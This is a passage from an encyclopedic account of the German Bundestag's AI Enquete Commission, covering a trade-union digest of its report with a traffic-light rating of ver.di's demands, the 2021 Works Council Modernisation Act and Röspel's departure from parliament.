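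In 2020, the commission believed that no AI system came anywhere near human abilities. It noted that scientists disagreed about how close AI could ever come, and thought AI was very unlikely to get there in the short or medium term. So it considered only narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) that was already in use or realistic within a few years. This was practical for a body with two years to finish its work, but its recommendations were therefore not designed for much more capable systems.

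AI has since advanced much faster than the commission expected. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It largely matches the commission's advice to focus rules on high-risk uses, but it also covers general-purpose models.

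### An edition for trade unionists

In November 2020 Röspel and Schröder published a much shorter selection from the report for trade unionists and others interested in employees' rights. Schröder and Röspel (2020) explained that hardly anyone could keep track of the full 800 pages. They reprinted passages unchanged and gave page numbers, so that unions could quote them in negotiations and when lobbying parliament. INPUT Consulting, a non-profit company in Stuttgart that had worked with Schröder for years, edited and published the text.

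They said openly that they had chosen passages for their relevance to working life, their support for positions that unions had already adopted, and their usefulness to people negotiating over AI in their own companies. They also listed Schröder's personal preferences among the criteria. The edition is therefore convenient for finding what unions could use from the report, but unreliable for judging the report's overall balance.

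Schröder also rated how far the commission had taken up 21 demands that ver.di had made on AI, using the colours of a traffic light:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 15 | a ban on autonomous weapons; AI that people can control at all times; early involvement of employees; clear labelling of chatbots |
| Partly met | 4 | a legal right to lifelong training; a data protection law for employees; social insurance contributions from online platforms; a fair distribution of work |
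| Not met | 2 | state-funded part-time work for people in training; encouragement and protection for whistleblowers |

Schröder was judging the results of negotiations in which he had taken part, so his ratings may overstate the unions' success. He also gave full marks for some demands that no commission could fulfil, such as that AI should create more jobs than it destroys. His ratings show only how far he thought the commission agreed with ver.di. Most of the demands he did not count as fully met would have required new legal rights or more money.

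The edition's list comes closest to the problem of losing control of AI in its demand that people must be able to control AI at all times. Schröder counted this demand as met. But the commission was writing about narrow systems, for which control mainly means that someone can understand a decision, correct it or switch the system off. The commission had also acknowledged that people often find the behaviour of learning systems hard to understand.

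### Works councils and AI

Some of the commission's ideas became law within a few months. On 21 May 2021 the Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act, which Hubertus Heil, the SPD labour minister, had drafted. Röspel and Kolbe welcomed it the same day in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021) ("Works councils") as a first step that took up recommendations from the AI commission.

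The Act made it easier for works councils to bring in an expert on AI. Previously a council had to show that it needed one, but the Act presumed the need when the council had to assess an AI system. Employers had to consult the council when they planned to use AI in working procedures. The Act made clear that a council's existing right to approve the criteria for hiring, transfers or dismissals still applied if an AI system drew up the criteria. Councils could also propose training measures and continue to meet by video after the pandemic.

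Röspel and Kolbe had wanted works councils to be able to follow an AI system after its introduction and prevent discriminatory results, as the project group had recommended. They blamed the CDU/CSU, the SPD's coalition partner, for blocking a right of co-determination that covered the whole process. A federal election was four months away, so both parties had reason to stress their differences. But the gap they described was real, because being consulted about a plan does not let a council stop a system that later goes wrong.

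It is hard to say how much of the law was due to the commission, or to Röspel. The SPD and the unions had long wanted stronger works councils, and Heil's ministry might have proposed similar rules anyway. The commission at least gave them recommendations on AI that members of several parties had supported.

### After parliament

Röspel left the Bundestag at the September 2021 election, after 23 years, and Timo Schisanowski won his constituency for the SPD. Röspel's reasons for leaving are unclear, and so is most of what he has done since. No post, talk or public statement of his on AI is known after the works council statement of May 2021.
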